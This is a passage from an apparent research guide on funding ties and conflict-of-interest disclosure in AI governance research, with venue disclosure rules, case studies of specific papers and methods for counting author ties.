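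Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, worth $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested $500 million before it collapsed, and the sale of its stake in 2024 raised $884 million to repay customers. It is unclear whether Tallinn still holds his shares.

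Moving Anthropic shares to a charity removes the chance of private profit, but the charity still has an interest in the company because it can give away more if Anthropic does well. The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer interest in a lab's success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the foundation's value at roughly $130 billion, much of it a 26% stake in OpenAI. The searcher should therefore record a grant from the foundation as closer to lab funding than one from Coefficient Giving.

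### Donations from lab employees

Lab employees also donate to organisations that study the labs. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal wealth. It received nothing directly from the companies. Transluce reports these figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which follows AEF-1, an independence standard for AI evaluators.

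Few organisations disclose this much, but the figures exclude donors who had left a lab and kept their shares, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a lab when they gave. The figures also don't show how many people gave. An organisation has more to lose from upsetting one donor who supplies 32% of its revenue than from upsetting one of 32 donors who supply 1% each.

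Other nonprofits vary in their policies on industry money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, which tests advanced models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

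These policies are about to matter more. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited Forbes estimates that six of them had $3.7 billion each. After a new funding round the following month, Transformer valued each pledge alone at about $5.4 billion, or $37.8 billion for all seven. These estimates can change too much in a few weeks for an institute to base its budget on them.

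In the largest projection, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have $370 billion for philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that spending a tenth of that each year would come to around $40 billion, less than 10% of all US giving. This assumes both companies go public as planned. Much of the money may go to causes such as global health.

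Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. Even a small part of that money would transform AI governance research, where grants of a few million dollars are large. Anthropic's revised safety policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. If that covers only a reviewer's own holdings, a reviewer whose donors own Anthropic shares could still qualify.

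TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutiny just when the case for it was growing. Organisations in this field are already used to sharp swings in revenue. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, took in $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Coefficient Giving then awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025.

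### Critics see one network

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that all these links belong to one structure. The paper is aimed most directly at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter calling on AI companies to use independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and the Forum's members. In that map, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among them all. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy, held a fellowship at CSET and ran a programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight.

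Bak-Coleman expects readers to object that some investors have given their stakes to charity and that former lab employees have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman replies that the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about the whole structure would trust an evaluator less, regardless of individual motives, and asks how people would react to the same arrangement in oil or tobacco.

The map is good evidence that the links exist but weaker evidence of how much each one matters, since a fellowship that ended years ago and a grant that pays most of an institute's salaries both count as connections. Bak-Coleman describes the map as far from exhaustive, used AI extensively to make it and invites corrections, so each link is worth checking at its source. The map covers evaluators rather than people who write governance papers, although the same foundations often fund both.

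*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Open Philanthropy and its successor had directed $336 million to AI safety research since 2017. This sum is often misreported as the amount that went to evaluators of Anthropic. The article later says the foundation spent the same sum on all causes since 2011, which can't be right because the foundation has given away $7 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports more than $580 million for building the field of AI safety. Neither figure shows what Anthropic's evaluators received.

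### What the foundations' defenders reply

The simplest defence of foundation funding is that Coefficient Giving, unlike a tobacco company that pays for research, has no product that a favourable paper would help sell. Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". This defence is convincing for Open Philanthropy's early grants, which it made before Anthropic existed. It is less convincing for the years when Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares, and it does not apply to donors who still work at a lab.

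Defenders also point out that foundations fund work that would constrain labs. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose lead author came from GovAI, called for rules that would cost developers money. But Open Philanthropy has not always wanted more regulation. When it explained the CSET grant, it worried that heavy government involvement in AI might be premature and harmful. Some campaigners think it still favours mild constraints. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A foundation can have many reasons to turn down an applicant, so the refusal proves little, but it is a reason to look at what a funder rejects as well as what it supports.

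*Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies on safety. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. This record doesn't fit either side's argument well, and nobody knows what scores a rater with other funders would have given.

The third defence is that the money comes without restrictions. Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default, though its staff check in on most grants, commonly every six months. GovAI could publish what it liked with its general support. But it received such support in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and an institute that depends on renewals has a reason to stay on good terms with its funder even when its current grant is unrestricted. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider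 its support for CSET if the founding director left.

Perhaps the best argument for the foundations is the lack of alternatives. Berger says that governments move too slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves. Without philanthropy, many people who now study labs from outside would be working for one or would have left the subject. This dependence is a reason to want more funders, as Coefficient Giving does. It has admitted that it holds a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked others to correct its blind spots.

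### Money and commitment to a cause

Much of the dispute is about whether believing in a cause is a conflict of interest. A person has a financial interest in a policy if it would change what they own or earn. Someone committed to a cause wants the policy because they think it is right, and if they change their mind, they may lose friends and some reputation, but their wealth stays the same.

A foundation that owns no shares in a lab can be committed to a cause without having a financial interest in it. But its commitment can create a financial interest for the people who work on its grants. For example, a researcher at an institute devoted to preventing AI catastrophes may risk their job by concluding that such catastrophes are very unlikely, even though the funder has no money at stake in that conclusion.

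Foundations also affect who becomes an expert. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew on interviews with people in AI safety and related fields. They found that effective altruist organisations saw producing academic expertise as the main challenge in AI safety. One computer science professor, however, told them that moving into safety would have meant losing funding. On this account, an official who counts signatures will find more academics worried about catastrophic risk than there would have been without the grants, even if nobody writes something they don't believe.

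Authors should arguably disclose their commitments as well as their funding, since commitments can influence advice at least as strongly as money. Disclosure would also help readers notice when several signatories belong to the same movement and share its assumptions. But a rule about beliefs has no obvious limit. It would have to cover party politics and religion, and apply to critics of the labs and foundations as well as their supporters. No public record could show whether an author had complied. Labels such as "effective altruist" also make it easy to dismiss an argument without reading it.

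Authors should disclose interests that others can check, including grants to their institute that help pay for their work, board seats and advisory roles even if unpaid, and shares they have pledged to charity but still own. They don't need to state their beliefs, but they should state the funder's purpose. An official who reads only the name "Coefficient Giving" may take it for a neutral research council, and half a sentence about its work on catastrophic risks from AI would prevent that.

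## Checking what the papers disclose against what their venues require

A tie that appears in public records but not in the paper is an omission, but whether the author broke a rule depends on the venue's policy. Journals, conferences and institutes differ in which kinds of tie authors must disclose and how many years back they must look, and some don't ask authors to disclose ties at all. An academic may have to report a consulting contract in *Science* but not in a report on an institute's website. The searcher therefore needs the venue's policy as it stood on the day of submission.

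### How far back authors must look

*Nature* asks authors about ties from the past three years, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) from the past four and *Science* from the past five. A tie that has ended should be disclosed if it ended within that period before the paper was submitted. If an academic stopped consulting for a lab in June 2021 and submitted a paper on AI licensing in January 2025, three years and seven months later, PNAS and *Science* would expect the author to disclose the contract, but *Nature* would not.

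Under their *Competing Interests* policy, Springer's journals instead count three years back from the start of the work, which matters for slow projects. If the licensing paper grew out of a workshop in January 2024, the contract would fall within Springer's three years but outside *Nature*'s. Authors must also report older interests that readers could reasonably think had influenced the work.

The best-known disclosure form comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and other editors have borrowed from it. The *Declaration of competing interests* from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) follows its two-part structure. Authors first list all support for the manuscript, from planning onwards. They then list grants, consulting and other ties from the past 36 months. A grant that paid for a paper's planning four years ago belongs in the first part,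 even though it is too old for the second.

Look-back periods matter only for ties that have ended, so they never excuse an author from reporting shares that he or she still owns.

| Venue or form | Look-back period | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Three years | Covers commentaries and unpaid roles |
| Springer journals | Three years before the work began | Older interests count if they could seem influential |
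| ICMJE form | 36 months | Support for the manuscript counts from planning onwards |
| PNAS | Four years | Would cover the contract in the example |
| *Science* | Five years | Longest of the periods here |
| arXiv | None | No competing-interest form |

### Which ties count

A disclosure rule written for laboratory research might miss most of the conflicts of interest that matter in a policy paper. In 2018, *Nature* widened its rule to require authors to report non-financial interests, such as unpaid seats on a company's advisory board, according to The Publication Plan's *Nature journals ask for disclosure of non-financial conflicts of interest* (2018). The rule covers commentaries and reviews as well as research articles, so it applies to an academic's opinion piece about AI regulation.

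*Competing interests*, the policy of the large open-access publisher PLOS, covers more of the ties found in AI governance. It includes paid and unpaid relationships with funding bodies, research institutions and charities, and membership of lobbying or advocacy organisations. Under that wording, an academic would have to declare an unpaid board seat at a group campaigning for stricter AI laws, or an unpaid role advising Open Philanthropy.

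PLOS also lists personal convictions related to a paper's topic. Cambridge University Press' *Competing interests and funding* includes ideological, political and religious interests, and ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* mentions intellectual beliefs. Rules about beliefs are hard to apply, and a searcher can't reasonably record an undisclosed belief as an omission the way they could an undisclosed board seat.

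ICMJE also tells authors to avoid agreements with sponsors, commercial or not, that interfere with their access to data or their freedom to publish. Journals may ask to see these agreements in confidence, which would let an editor read the terms of a lab's grant.

Since 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has required accepted papers to end with a section on funding and competing interests. Authors leave this section out of the anonymous version sent to reviewers, so reviewers assess the paper without knowing who paid for it. This sensibly protects authors from prejudice, but it also means that peer review at NeurIPS does not test whether funding or competing interests have shaped a paper.

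Many governance papers first appear in the venues with the weakest disclosure rules. arXiv, the preprint server where AI researchers post most of their papers, screens submissions but has no competing-interest form. An institute that publishes its own reports sets its own rules, if any, and may list its donors on its website without disclosing an author's consulting work.

### Four places where a tie can appear

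A paper's small print has up to four parts, though readers often treat them together as "the disclosure". An author can fill in one part honestly and still leave out a tie.

Authors choose which affiliations to list, and many people with two jobs list only one. Reuel and colleagues list both Stanford and the start-up Virtue AI as Sanmi Koyejo's affiliations. A July 2025 *Science* article lists only Stanford and discloses Koyejo's role as a cofounder of Virtue AI in a note at the end. Both papers disclose the tie, but only the paper by Reuel and colleagues does so on the first page.

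Acknowledgements sometimes include funders but seldom list the employers of the people thanked. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues thank 41 people by name, including Paul Christiano and Daniela Amodei, without giving anyone's employer. Only readers who know the field can tell how much of the feedback came from people at OpenAI.

A funding statement identifies who paid for the work. Consulting fees and shares don't belong there, because they didn't pay for the paper. General support for an institute is harder to classify. The Royal Society's *Authorship and competing interests* requires authors to declare funding received "for the work described in the paper". A researcher whose salary comes from an institute's unrestricted grant could read that either way, because the grant paid for the hours spent writing but the funder didn't know about the paper.

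A competing-interest statement is meant to cover whatever the other disclosures miss, and it depends most on the author's own judgement. In one of Springer's suggested wordings, the authors declare no conflicts "relevant to the content of this article", which leaves them to decide what is relevant. In another, they certify that they have no involvement with any organisation that has a financial or non-financial interest in the subject. Hardly any academic who writes about AI regulation could truthfully sign the second, since universities themselves want cheaper computing power and access to models.

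Many publishers ask for both a funding statement and a competing-interests statement, as many of Cambridge's publications require, and the two can seem to contradict each other. Suppose a team surveys machine-learning researchers about AI risk, names an Open Philanthropy grant as its funding and declares no competing interests. Both statements can be correct if the venue treats a grant for the work purely as funding. But PLOS's wording counts relationships with funding bodies as competing interests, so the second statement would be wrong there. That error is much less serious than omitting the grant, because readers still learn about the money from the funding statement.

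### What three large papers disclose

The 2020 report has 59 authors and discloses their employment well, with a title page that lists 30 institutions, including companies. Its acknowledgements name no funder, although five authors listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation and four listed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both institutions had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

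Brundage and colleagues explain on the title page that, except for the five corresponding authors, inclusion as an author does not imply endorsement of every part of the report. The other 54 may have written one section, reviewed another or contributed ideas at the workshop. The note is candid and probably necessary with so many people, but it makes the report's ties harder to interpret because nobody can match an author's tie to the recommendations that the author supports.

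Reuel and colleagues include a similar note. Their paper has 33 authors, but only the two lead authors, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, endorse all of it. Bucknall is listed at Oxford, but according to a footnote he did the work while at GovAI. This reveals an indirect tie to Open Philanthropy that the Oxford affiliation alone would not show.

The paper also lists its authors' support person by person, including an OpenAI grant and money from Google and Open Philanthropy. This is more useful than a single list of funders at the end because the searcher can see who received each grant. The disclosure still covers only support, so a reader learns of Koyejo's company from the title page instead.

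Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called for governments to license the most capable systems and to be ready to halt their development. All 25 authors appear under universities or research institutes, so the title page gives no hint of industry involvement. The acknowledgements give a different picture:

- Jeff Clune was a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind.
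- Anca Dragan had joined Google DeepMind, but only after the authors had written the manuscript.
- Gillian Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023.
- Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.
- Dawn Song was president of Oasis Labs, Trevor Darrell had cofounded Prompt AI, and Pieter Abbeel had cofounded covariant.ai and was a partner at an investment firm.

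That makes seven of 25 authors with past or present company roles. The entries for Dragan and Hadfield are especially good because they give the timing. Without it, a reader might assume that Dragan wrote the paper as a DeepMind employee. Hadfield's OpenAI role was listed among her affiliations in both the 2020 report and *Frontier AI Regulation*. By 2024 the role had ended, and it was listed with its dates in the acknowledgements instead. If it ended in December 2023, she would no longer have to report it after the end of 2026 under a three-year rule, or after the end of 2028 under a five-year rule.

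The list also includes David Krueger's seat on the board of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit advocacy group that campaigned for AI legislation. He had also been a research director for the UK government's task force on foundation models.

These details come from the authors' free copy, which refers readers to the definitive version that *Science* published on 20 May 2024. A searcher can use the free copy to establish a tie, but needs the statement printed in *Science* to allege that someone broke the journal's rule, because journals edit such statements and authors may correct them in proof.

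### The dispute over "A Path"

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), published on 24 September 2024, argued that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of AI's risks before adopting "highly committal policy". It mentions the debate over SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. California's governor was then deciding whether to sign the bill, and he vetoed it five days later. The article lists only university and research institute affiliations for its 17 authors, and the original text contains no statement about funding or outside posts.

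Stephen Casper, Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected the following February. They name the five authors whom they accuse of leaving out company ties:

- Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta.
- Fei-Fei Li had cofounded World Labs.
- Percy Liang had cofounded Together AI.
- Ion Stoica had cofounded Databricks and Anyscale.
- Gaël Varoquaux had cofounded :probabl.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a policymaker might read the article very differently after learning this. Pineau's job alone makes the article a lab–academic governance paper by this reference's definition, although readers couldn't tell from the title page.

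The critics are right that the article did not tell readers about these ties. They also claim that the omission "fails to meet standards for ethical disclosure in research", but they don't name a rule that applied. Bommasani and colleagues published the article on their own website, and Stanford Law School lists it under blog postings. No journal had asked them for a disclosure statement. If they had submitted the same text to *Nature* as a commentary, they would have had to report the ties.

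The critics also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive. Anyone who worked in AI could have known about Pineau's job at Meta or Stoica's companies, so the authors were hardly keeping them secret. A legislator's assistant would have been less likely to know, and the reason for disclosure is to inform readers like that, whether or not anyone hid anything.

The critics were too lenient in leaving out Song, who also signed the article. The paper by Bengio and colleagues had listed her as president of Oasis Labs four months earlier, so at least six of the 17 authors had company ties. By July 2025, three more had declared company roles: Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to Nvidia, and Koyejo had cofounded Virtue AI. If all three roles had begun by September 2024, the total then was nine. Casper and colleagues don't say what made a company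 count, but they may have left out Song because Oasis Labs had less at stake in AI rules than Meta did.

#### The amendment and the *Science* version

A note added to the article in October 2024, before the critique came out, says that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the views are their own. Casper and colleagues quote the note in a footnote and reply that the conflicts are still undisclosed. They are right, because a reader learns that some of the 17 have other posts but can't find out who, or whether those posts are at an AI company such as Meta. The note may even make things worse for authors with no outside posts, since it leaves all 17 under suspicion.

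Neither side seems to have continued the argument in public, though Casper and colleagues thank Song and Bommasani for discussions. The closest thing to a reply is in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which cites Casper and colleagues on the risk of industry pressure. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS has an "extensive funding dependence" on the AI industry and that industry is well represented among attendees, but argues that the conference can manage this much as it already handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That passage does not answer the charge about the 2024 article.

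A better answer came on 31 July 2025, when *Science* published a revised and expanded version with 20 authors. It cites the critique and warns that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, which was one of the critics' main points. It also recommends that outside testers of AI models disclose whether developers pay them. Its acknowledgements declare outside roles for ten of its authors, by initials.

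The declarations include Li's post at World Labs, Stoica's chairmanship of Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's links to Together AI and several other companies. They also cover Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who sat on the board of Inflection AI, an AI developer, and had not signed the 2024 article. Some entries give little detail. For example, the note says that Li "is at" World Labs, but not that she cofounded it. No entry discloses how much anyone earns or whether they own shares.

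Two of the five people the critics named, Pineau and Varoquaux, have no entry in the printed note. The note includes at least one past role, Choi's consulting for the research institute Ai2, so Pineau's departure from Meta that spring does not by itself explain her omission. *Science*'s five-year period would also cover a job that ended two months before. Varoquaux's missing role is at :probabl. The note does not show what either of them told the editors, and *Science* may have decided what to print.

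The change from 2024 to 2025 is strong evidence that venue rules work. Most of the same people wrote both versions, on the same subject, within a year. They first listed no company ties on their own website, then added a vague note there, but named about 20 outside roles in a journal with a disclosure rule. The critique may also have helped, and the two effects can't be separated from a single case.

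#### What the critics disclose

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a critique by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, appeared as a preprint and among the blog posts of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Casper and Hadfield-Menell list MIT as their affiliation, and Krueger lists the Montreal institute Mila. In the acknowledgements, they thank nine people but do not name a funder or declare any interests.

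The most relevant omission is Krueger's seat on the board of the Center for AI Policy, which he had declared in the paper with Bengio nine months earlier. If he still held it in February 2025, he was criticising a call for caution about regulation while helping to run a group that campaigned for regulation. PLOS's rule on advocacy organisations would cover the seat. The seat is a weaker interest than a share in a company that regulation might harm, and Casper and colleagues limited their complaint to for-profit ties. Still, disclosing it would also help a reader who needs to know about Stoica's companies.

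The critics' omission suggests that academics on both sides forget or neglect to disclose when no one asks them to, but it does not make the critics' complaint wrong.

### The papers compared

| Paper | Where it appeared | Companies on the title page | What the notes and acknowledgements add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | Authors' website and arXiv | OpenAI, Google, Intel and others | One author's earlier work at OpenAI; limited endorsement; no funder |
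| Bengio and colleagues (2024) | *Science*; free copy on arXiv | None | Company roles of seven authors; one advocacy board seat |
| Bommasani and colleagues (2024) | Authors' website | None | Nothing at first; later a note about "unlisted affiliations" |
| *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) | arXiv and ICLR blog posts | None | Thanks to nine people; no funder or interests |
| Reuel and colleagues (2025) | arXiv, after review on the public site OpenReview | Cohere for AI, Hugging Face, Virtue AI | Support listed by author; one author's earlier work at GovAI; limited endorsement |
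| *Science* version of "A Path" (2025) | *Science* | None | Outside roles of ten authors |

The table is a poor guide to which papers have the most conflicted authors. Bengio and colleagues' paper declares company roles for seven of its 25 authors. The original "A Path" declares none for its 17, although at least six had such roles, which is a higher proportion. Ranking papers by declared ties would count against authors who publish in journals that ask about such ties.

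### Broken rules and missing rules

To show that an author broke a venue's disclosure rule, the searcher has to establish that the rule was in force at the time, that it covered this kind of tie, and that the tie fell within the look-back period. The searcher also has to rule out that the author reported the tie but the journal did not print it.

By that standard, the records don't show a breach in the 2020 report, the original "A Path" or the preprint of the critique, because nobody had set a rule for those texts. The only possible breach among the papers in the table is in the *Science* version of "A Path", and it remains unproven for both Pineau and Varoquaux. The fair next step would be to ask them, and then the editors. Journals expect such questions, and Cambridge, for example, asks anyone who suspects an undisclosed interest to tell the relevant editor.

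ICMJE treats a deliberate failure to report a tie as a form of misconduct. If an author forgot a small grant or misunderstood which years the form covered, a published correction can fix the mistake. Such mistakes are likely on papers with many authors, because one corresponding author often collects declarations from dozens of people. A searcher who finds an undisclosed tie should therefore write "not disclosed in the paper" rather than "concealed" unless there is evidence of intent.

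An official who relies on a paper needs to know about a salary from Meta even if the authors' website had no disclosure policy. It is therefore useful to record, for each missing tie, both whether the paper disclosed it and whether a rule required disclosure. Because the rules depend on the venue, an author could in principle avoid disclosure by choosing a venue with no rule. None of the papers here provides evidence of that, and wanting to publish quickly is enough to explain posting an article online while a governor is considering a bill.

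A full disclosure statement in a journal may not reach the people who act on the paper. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the university's announcement of the *Science* version, describes the authors as leading experts from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Carnegie Endowment. An official who read only that description would not learn that half of them had declared outside roles.

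The same is true of the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned, by Bommasani and colleagues. Its title page lists eight of the *Science* authors, with their roles in the report, under universities and the Carnegie Endowment. Four of the eight (Cuéllar, Li, Liang and Song) declared company roles in *Science* the month after the report came out.

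## Counting how many papers and authors have ties

Nobody appears to have published a count of ties across governance papers by lab and university authors. Two studies look similar but don't count ties. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* took 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, selected 1,178 on safety and reliability, and compared the companies' papers with the universities'. It counts a Stanford professor with a Google grant only as Stanford. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their own interests and looked for them in 100 news articles, so it covers events rather than authors.

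Counting ties takes more patience than skill, but the searcher has to set the rules before starting, because the same paper can have no ties under one rule and a tie for every academic author under another.

### Rates and formulas

A count of governance papers should report three rates:

- The rate per paper is the number of papers with at least one tied academic coauthor, divided by the number of papers in the sample.
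- The rate per academic coauthor is the number of academics with a tie, divided by the number of academics in the sample. Each person counts once, however many papers they signed.
- The disclosure rate is the number of ties that the papers disclose, divided by the number of ties that the search found.

None of these counts include lab employees. Every lab–academic governance paper has at least one, so including them would make the rate per paper 100% regardless of what the search found.

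The rate per paper makes the best headline but is the easiest to misread, because it rises with the number of authors. If each of the *n* academics on a paper independently has a probability *p* of having a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 20%.

| Academics on the paper | Chance of at least one tie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
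| 17 | 98% |

With eight academics on each paper, "83% of papers have at least one academic with a tie" and "20% of academics have a tie" can describe the same people. Critics of the labs will be tempted to quote the higher figure, and defenders the lower one.

Ties are rarely independent in practice, since people from one institute share its funders and often write together. If ties clustered so strongly that either all eight academics on a paper had one or none did, the rate per paper would fall to 20%. The formula therefore shows how long author lists can raise the rate per paper, but it can't be used to calculate that rate from the rate per author, or the reverse. A searcher should publish both rates, along with the typical number of academics per paper.

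Counting each person once also matters in a small field. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and *Frontier AI Regulation* both list Gillian Hadfield, so adding up their author lists would count her OpenAI tie twice. Counting signatures is reasonable if the aim is to describe the names an official sees, but the result should be labeled as a rate per signature.

The disclosure rate also needs one look-back period for every paper, such as the five years before publication, whatever the venue's own rule.

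### A worked count of *Frontier AI Regulation*

Eight of the paper's 24 authors give a university affiliation. The title page shows the following about them.

| Academic coauthor | University | Other affiliation or note | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | Virginia | GovAI, Brookings Institution | Foundation, through GovAI |
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge | None | None shown |
| Justin Bullock | Washington | Convergence Analysis | None shown |
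| Tantum Collins | Harvard | GETTING-Plurality Network | None shown |
| Gillian Hadfield | Toronto | OpenAI, Vector Institute | Lab |
| Noam Kolt | Toronto | None | None shown |
| Yonadav Shavit | Harvard | Contractor for OpenAI | Lab |
| Robert Trager | UCLA | GovAI | Foundation, through GovAI |

Two of the eight academic coauthors (25%) have a tie to a lab. The rate per paper is 100%, because there is only one paper and a single tie is enough to count it.

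Korinek and Trager count as having an indirect tie because GovAI had foundation money at the time. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023) dates Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to May 2023, two months before their paper came out. Including this tie brings the rate to four in eight, or 50%. The amount is less certain than the date, because an earlier version of the grant page, from Open Philanthropy, listed $1.5 million and was last updated in March 2024. The grant may therefore have been smaller when Korinek and Trager were writing.

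The 25% counts only direct ties to a lab, while the 50% also includes indirect ties to a foundation, so the two figures should be kept separate. The title page doesn't show whether GovAI paid either man.

The result also depends on who counts as an academic. Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett work at GovAI and list no university. If GovAI were counted as an academic institution, which it was when it was part of Oxford, there would be ten academics. The lab rate would fall to 20%, and the combined rate would rise to 60%.

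The paper has no funding or competing-interest statement from the title page to the end of the references. Its disclosure rate for the two lab ties is still 100%, but only because the count relied on the title page, which can't reveal ties the paper omits. The paper names GovAI but not GovAI's funder, so on a strict reading it discloses neither of the foundation ties. A wider search of CVs, grants and company posts could find more lab ties, but not fewer.

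The count weights all eight equally, although their influence differed. Only one of them, Korinek, is among the six lead authors, and the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. For a single paper, the table of names is more useful than the percentage.

Anderljung and colleagues warn that rules based on companies' expertise may favour industry, and they recommend that governments get detailed input from academia and civil society before acting on the paper's proposals. An official who follows that advice needs to know how many of the academics consulted also have ties to a lab.

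### The nearest field with a careful count

Academics who study social media depend on a few companies for data, much as those who study AI depend on labs for models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and four related journals, such as *Nature Human Behaviour*. The articles had 1,210 authors.

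For each author, the researchers looked for years in which the person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or written a paper with its employees. They used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every job and grant by hand against another source. A tie counted if it fell within the look-back period of the journal that published the article.

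| What the search looked for | Share of papers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% | 15–25% |
| A tie found in public records | 49% | 43–55% |
| A tie found, among 227 papers that declared no competing interests | 42% | 36–49% |

Someone who read only the papers would have found ties in a fifth of them, whereas the public records showed ties in about half.

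The non-disclosure rate in these results depends on the denominator. About 59% of the papers with ties did not disclose them. Among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Undisclosed cases make up roughly 30% of all 295 papers, which is the figure the news pages of *Science* reported, according to UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw "59%" in one article and "nearly one-third" in another might reasonably think one was wrong.

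The study's most debatable choice is to count past collaboration as a tie. Writing with a company's employees was the most common tie, followed by funding, and jobs were fairly rare. Some readers wouldn't consider one joint paper from three years ago a conflict of interest, and a count limited to money and jobs would probably have been below 49%. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found much the same mix of ties in papers that disclosed something and papers that disclosed nothing, so the missing disclosures can't be explained by authors who report their grants but think coauthorship too trivial to mention.

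#### A few people hold most of the ties

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but 49% of the papers did. These real data show the same effect as the table of author lists above.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured how concentrated the ties were by counting "company-years", the number of years in which each company funded an author or collaborated with them. The average author had 1.27 company-years, and the highest count was 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all company-years. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were more likely than not to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. It is unclear whether companies seek out prominent researchers or whether company data and money help researchers become prominent.

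Including the academics who edited the papers raises the share of papers with a tie from 49% to 66%, or 194 of 295. Adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, based on 82 who had agreed to be named, raises it to about 80%. Editors' ties matter because an editor can reject a paper, but much of the increase comes from counting more people. These wider counts can't be applied to a governance paper that an institute publishes on its own website without outside review.

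A simple count of papers may also understate the share of policymakers' reading that has ties. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, by measures such as citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. If that ratio held for an official's reading, about two-thirds of the papers they read would have ties, rather than half.

#### Ties vary by topic

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cited. Papers on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis had ties about as often as expected. Ties were more common than expected in papers on why people share misinformation and less common in papers on how platforms behave. That pattern would suit companies that would rather discuss users' choices than their own algorithms, but the study can't show whether companies changed what researchers did or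 chose researchers who were already interested in misinformation.

Studies that count ties in AI governance should report rates by topic. If half the academics writing about voluntary standards had lab ties and almost none of those writing about liability did, an average of 25% across both topics would be far from the rate for either.

### Estimating what the search missed

Public records leave out a great deal of company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated how much by checking the records against posted CVs in which some of the editors list their grants. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in published funding statements or in companies' lists of awards. Because the sample of editors was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

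Dividing 49% by 14% is not a valid way to correct the main result. The error is obvious here because it gives 350% of papers, but it would be harder to spot if the numbers gave 80%.

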